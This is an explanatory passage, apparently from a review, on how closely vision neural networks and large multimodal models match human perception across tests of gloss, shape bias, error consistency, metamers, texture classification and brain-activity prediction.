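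log probability of image and label = log probability of label given image + log probability of image

They trained eleven versions, varying a weight called α from 0, where only the label term counts, to 1, where only the image term does. They compared the networks with people on six tests, including gloss judgements, error consistency, shape bias and which parts of a picture are useful for recognising the object. The most human-like version always had an α between about 0.3 and 0.8.

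That pattern alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the best of the eleven versions were random in each test, it would be an intermediate one in all six tests about 30% of the time ((9/11)⁶ ≈ 0.30). The version with α at 1 had also never learned to assign labels, so it was bound to do badly on tests that require them. The gradual trends are more convincing. For example, shape bias rose steadily as the image term gained weight, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed versions.

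The gloss test also shows why it matters to keep the design fixed. An earlier study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a classifier did, and presented this as evidence for generative learning. When both models had the same design, the pure classifier did better than the pure generative model, and a mixture did better than either. However, large image generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion were still closer to people on error consistency than any of the mixed networks. They had learned from far more varied data and from text, so the balance between the two terms is only one influence on how closely a model matches people.

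### Larger models and conflicting measures

More accurate models are not reliably more human-like, and results vary with the measure. Vision-language models did best on error consistency, and CLIP's representation leaned less towards visual properties than those of other networks. But people still couldn't recognise late-layer metamers from networks trained on very large collections. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two large general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the odd-one-out task. The Gemini models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before retraining, but did clearly worse than the models retrained on human judgements.

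Measures based on the brain rank the networks differently again. Brain-Score is a set of tests that measure how well a network's values predict activity in the brain's visual areas, and it also includes some tests of behaviour. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how well a network predicted activity in four visual areas and how well people recognised its metamers.

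de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found a similar mismatch for texture. They used 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes with names such as "striped" and "bumpy". For each of 12 convolutional networks, they recorded which features tended to occur together in a picture, the same kind of summary that style transfer uses for texture. A program then grouped the pictures by these summaries, and the researchers measured how much the groups revealed about the human classes.

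Identifying one of 47 classes takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the best grouping provided about 2.7, roughly enough to narrow the choice from 47 classes to seven. So although these networks often rely on texture, they don't organise textures the way people describe them. Some of the loss may come from the summary or the grouping method rather than the networks.

The networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better on texture (r = −0.13). With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Still, a network can be good at predicting brain activity during object recognition without representing textures as people do.

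The choice of layer can also change the result. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of various designs and sizes could match people's behaviour well. The last layer matched best in convolutional networks, but a middle layer did in vision transformers trained on images and text. Comparing only the last layer could therefore make such a transformer look less human-like than it is.

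The Gemini models in the odd-one-out test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree with people more. Anyone who can show a model pictures can measure its error consistency or ask it for the odd one out. Making metamers requires access to the model's internal values, so only the companies that own the leading commercial models can currently run that test on them.
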